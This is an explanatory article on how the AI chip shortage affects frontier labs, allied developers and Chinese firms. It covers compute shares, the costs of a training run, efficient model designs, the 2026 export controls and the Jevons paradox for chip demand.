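Frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so the richest of them can keep growing for a while by outbidding everyone else.

Suppose frontier developers use 40 of every 100 units of AI compute. World supply then doubles each year, but the developers insist on tripling theirs:

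| | World supply | Frontier developers | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| After one year | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| After two years | 400 | 360 | 40 |

In the first year, frontier AI is not delayed, while everyone else's supply grows by a third instead of tripling. In the second year, everyone else has to give up half their compute. The developers could not continue for a third year because they would need more than the whole world's supply. Real markets would probably stop them sooner, since banks, hospitals and online shops also pay for chips and many have long contracts. But the example shows that a shortage can barely slow frontier AI at first while making AI much harder to build elsewhere.

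The largest users were already far ahead of the rest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates from data centre power capacity that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts Google DeepMind close behind, at between 1 million and 2.5 million. Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI make up the rest of the top five. A large European gigafactory with 100,000 H100 equivalents would have about 6% of the compute OpenAI had then, and several users would share it.

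Companies with the most compute do not necessarily build the best models. Anthropic almost certainly had much less compute than OpenAI in 2025 and still produced models at the frontier. But it was still spending billions of dollars a year. Its compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Efficiency let Anthropic compete with richer companies, but Anthropic also needed a budget that few other developers could match.

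The shortage did not create this group of leaders, but it helps them stay ahead, because a newcomer with money and good researchers may have to wait for chips or pay short-term prices.

### Developers in allied countries

Allied countries have frontier researchers, but some work for American companies. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind, which developed Gemini 3 Pro, as British because it began in London and still has its headquarters there. DeepMind's researchers use Google's chips. Britain gains jobs and expertise, but the British government cannot decide how Google divides its compute.

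The French company Mistral is the clearest test of whether an independent developer in an allied country can keep up. In October 2026 it released Large 4, a trillion-weight model that anyone can download, according to The Next Web. Chip scarcity did not prevent Mistral from training a very large model, but the number of weights does not show how much compute the training took or how close the model came to the best American ones.

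A model of that size is also expensive to run. At one byte per weight, Large 4 needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H200 has 141, so a user would need at least eight just to load the model. In 2025 the Canadian developer Cohere released Command A, a model for businesses that it said could run on two GPUs. That makes sense in a shortage, since a bank can buy or rent two chips much more easily than eight or more. But making a model that businesses can run on a few chips is a different goal from building the most capable model in the world.

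#### Could an ally train a frontier model?

Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some allies already have enough chips for one large training run. Assume that an H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second in training, about 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers. A run of 10^26 calculations would then take:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

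The South Korean government's first purchase amounts to roughly 26,000 H100 equivalents, which could do this in a little under four months. The chips are in several places, though, and the largest cluster, with 4,080 B200s, would take about ten months on its own.

Waiting for better methods could be worthwhile. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety research institute MIRI, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of about 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. Even at the lower rate, the Korean cluster could match the same model in about three weeks if it started a year later.

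This estimate describes how fast a follower can reach a level others have already reached, so it is compatible with the slower gains that Ho and colleagues found at the frontier. Part of the gain comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which must already exist. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the smaller model kept 97% of the original's abilities using 3% of the training compute.

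A training run of the right size would not be enough to make South Korea a frontier developer, either. It would also need the methods and data, and thousands of smaller experiments to find out which work. In six months, Anthropic spent more than half of its $8.9 billion on research and development, over four times the $1.1 billion that South Korea budgeted for its first 13,000 chips. Much of the know-how comes from that research, and a competitor with a finished data centre still has to repeat it or wait for others to publish it.

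Chip scarcity is more likely to leave most allied developers some months behind the frontier than without capable models. The delay may not matter for translating documents or reading medical scans, but it matters more in areas such as cyber defence, where an attacker may be using the latest model.

### China as a harsher case

Chinese developers have had less compute than American ones since export controls began in 2022, and they have become known for efficient models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The final run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months.

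V3 saves compute through a design called mixture of experts, which divides parts of the model into many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time, or about 6%. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion at a time. All the weights still take up memory, but each piece of text needs far fewer calculations than it would if the model used every weight.

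These models support the view that developers can work around a shortage. In late 2026 the best models anyone could download were still Chinese, and they were some months behind the best American models. Without the controls, the gap might have been smaller, or Chinese companies might have put less effort into efficiency. Google and other American companies had used mixtures of experts before DeepSeek, so scarcity was not the only reason to adopt the design.

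Like Anthropic's 10^26 figure, DeepSeek's training cost of under $6 million covers only one run and leaves out earlier research and failed experiments. Chinese developers also relied more on Nvidia chips than on Chinese ones. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst Kok and colleagues interviewed, and many companies rented additional Nvidia chips abroad.

#### The warnings of November 2026

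In November 2026, new American controls made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips. Overseas data centres were supplying about 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute. The Business Times reported in *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) that cloud providers and smaller developers were looking into reserving capacity abroad before Washington acted.

On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access could slow development of a future version of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might scale back its long-term data-centre plans. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance.

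Chinese factories cannot quickly fill the gap. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the newest Chinese chips.

If a developer lost 30% of its compute once and its effective compute then kept growing twelvefold a year, it would recover the loss in less than two months. But China was also losing expected growth. The Institute for Progress had projected that Chinese companies' overseas compute would grow from about one million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If most of that increase does not arrive, the delay will keep growing.

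The warnings are the best evidence from China that scarcity slows development, because executives rarely want to tell investors that a product may be late. But the warnings are still forecasts, made within days of the rule. A late Hunyuan model in 2027 would be stronger evidence, especially if companies with enough chips released their models on time.

#### What carries over to allies

DeepSeek's methods carry over most easily to other developers. A French or Korean developer can read DeepSeek's papers, use a similar design and download the finished weights. That developer may benefit more than DeepSeek, because it can run the same model on newer chips. Some governments and businesses will not use a Chinese model for sensitive work, but they can still learn from its design.

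Early chip buyers probably have an advantage among U.S. allies too. Moonshot may have to rent compute from Alibaba, and an allied start-up may have to rent it from an American cloud company, so each would depend partly on a rival.

Most allies do not face the legal restrictions that China does. A German developer can buy Nvidia's best chips if it can pay and wait, rent them in Ireland or Texas, or use an American model over the internet. This makes a shortage much less severe for Germany than for China, but it gives German companies less reason to develop alternatives. Beijing can push Chinese firms towards Chinese chips, while most allied governments have no comparable domestic chips to offer.

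China also has a very large home market, many experienced AI engineers and several technology companies with huge budgets. Chip scarcity was one of several conditions that led to its efficient models. A small ally that receives few chips should not expect scarcity alone to produce a company like DeepSeek.

### Does efficiency reduce the demand for chips?

Efficiency lowers the number of chips needed for each task, but total demand for chips has risen. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Catanzaro makes the same point about AI, saying that people find new uses for something when it becomes more efficient.

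Whether a more efficient model reduces a company's need for chips depends on how much more customers use it. Suppose a company needs 100 chips to serve its customers, and a better model halves the number of chips needed per task. The company would then need 150 chips if customers asked for three times as many tasks, but only 75 if they asked for one and a half times as many.

AI has so far resembled the case with 150 chips more closely. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the cost of compute was falling steeply but use was growing faster, so total spending kept rising. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the raw computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do almost 1.8 times as much of this work as a year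 earlier, but chips were still short.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares supply and demand in tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. Supply was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. If the two had been equal at the start, supply would have covered 30% to 40% of demand a year later. Epoch AI calls the analysis informal and warns that the two figures are hard to compare directly. Demand also depends on price, so a tenfold rise at low subscription prices does not mean customers would pay the full cost of all those tokens.

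Demand may not keep growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its growth slowed and it made an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Customer demand may have been weakening, or the company may not have had enough chips to meet it. Its $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity suggests that a chip shortage was at least part of the problem.

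Competition has a similar effect in training. A developer that finds a method twice as efficient could use half as many chips for its next model, but a rival with the same method might use twice that number. Most developers therefore use the saved compute for more experiments or a better model. Efficiency would reduce demand for chips only if extra compute stopped improving models much, or if developers could no longer afford it.

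A buyer with a fixed amount of work is in a better position. A hospital in Lyon that analyses 1,000 scans a day needs half as many chips when its model becomes twice as efficient, whatever OpenAI does with its own savings. But it may pay more to rent each chip, and if rents rise by 50%, its bill falls by only a quarter.
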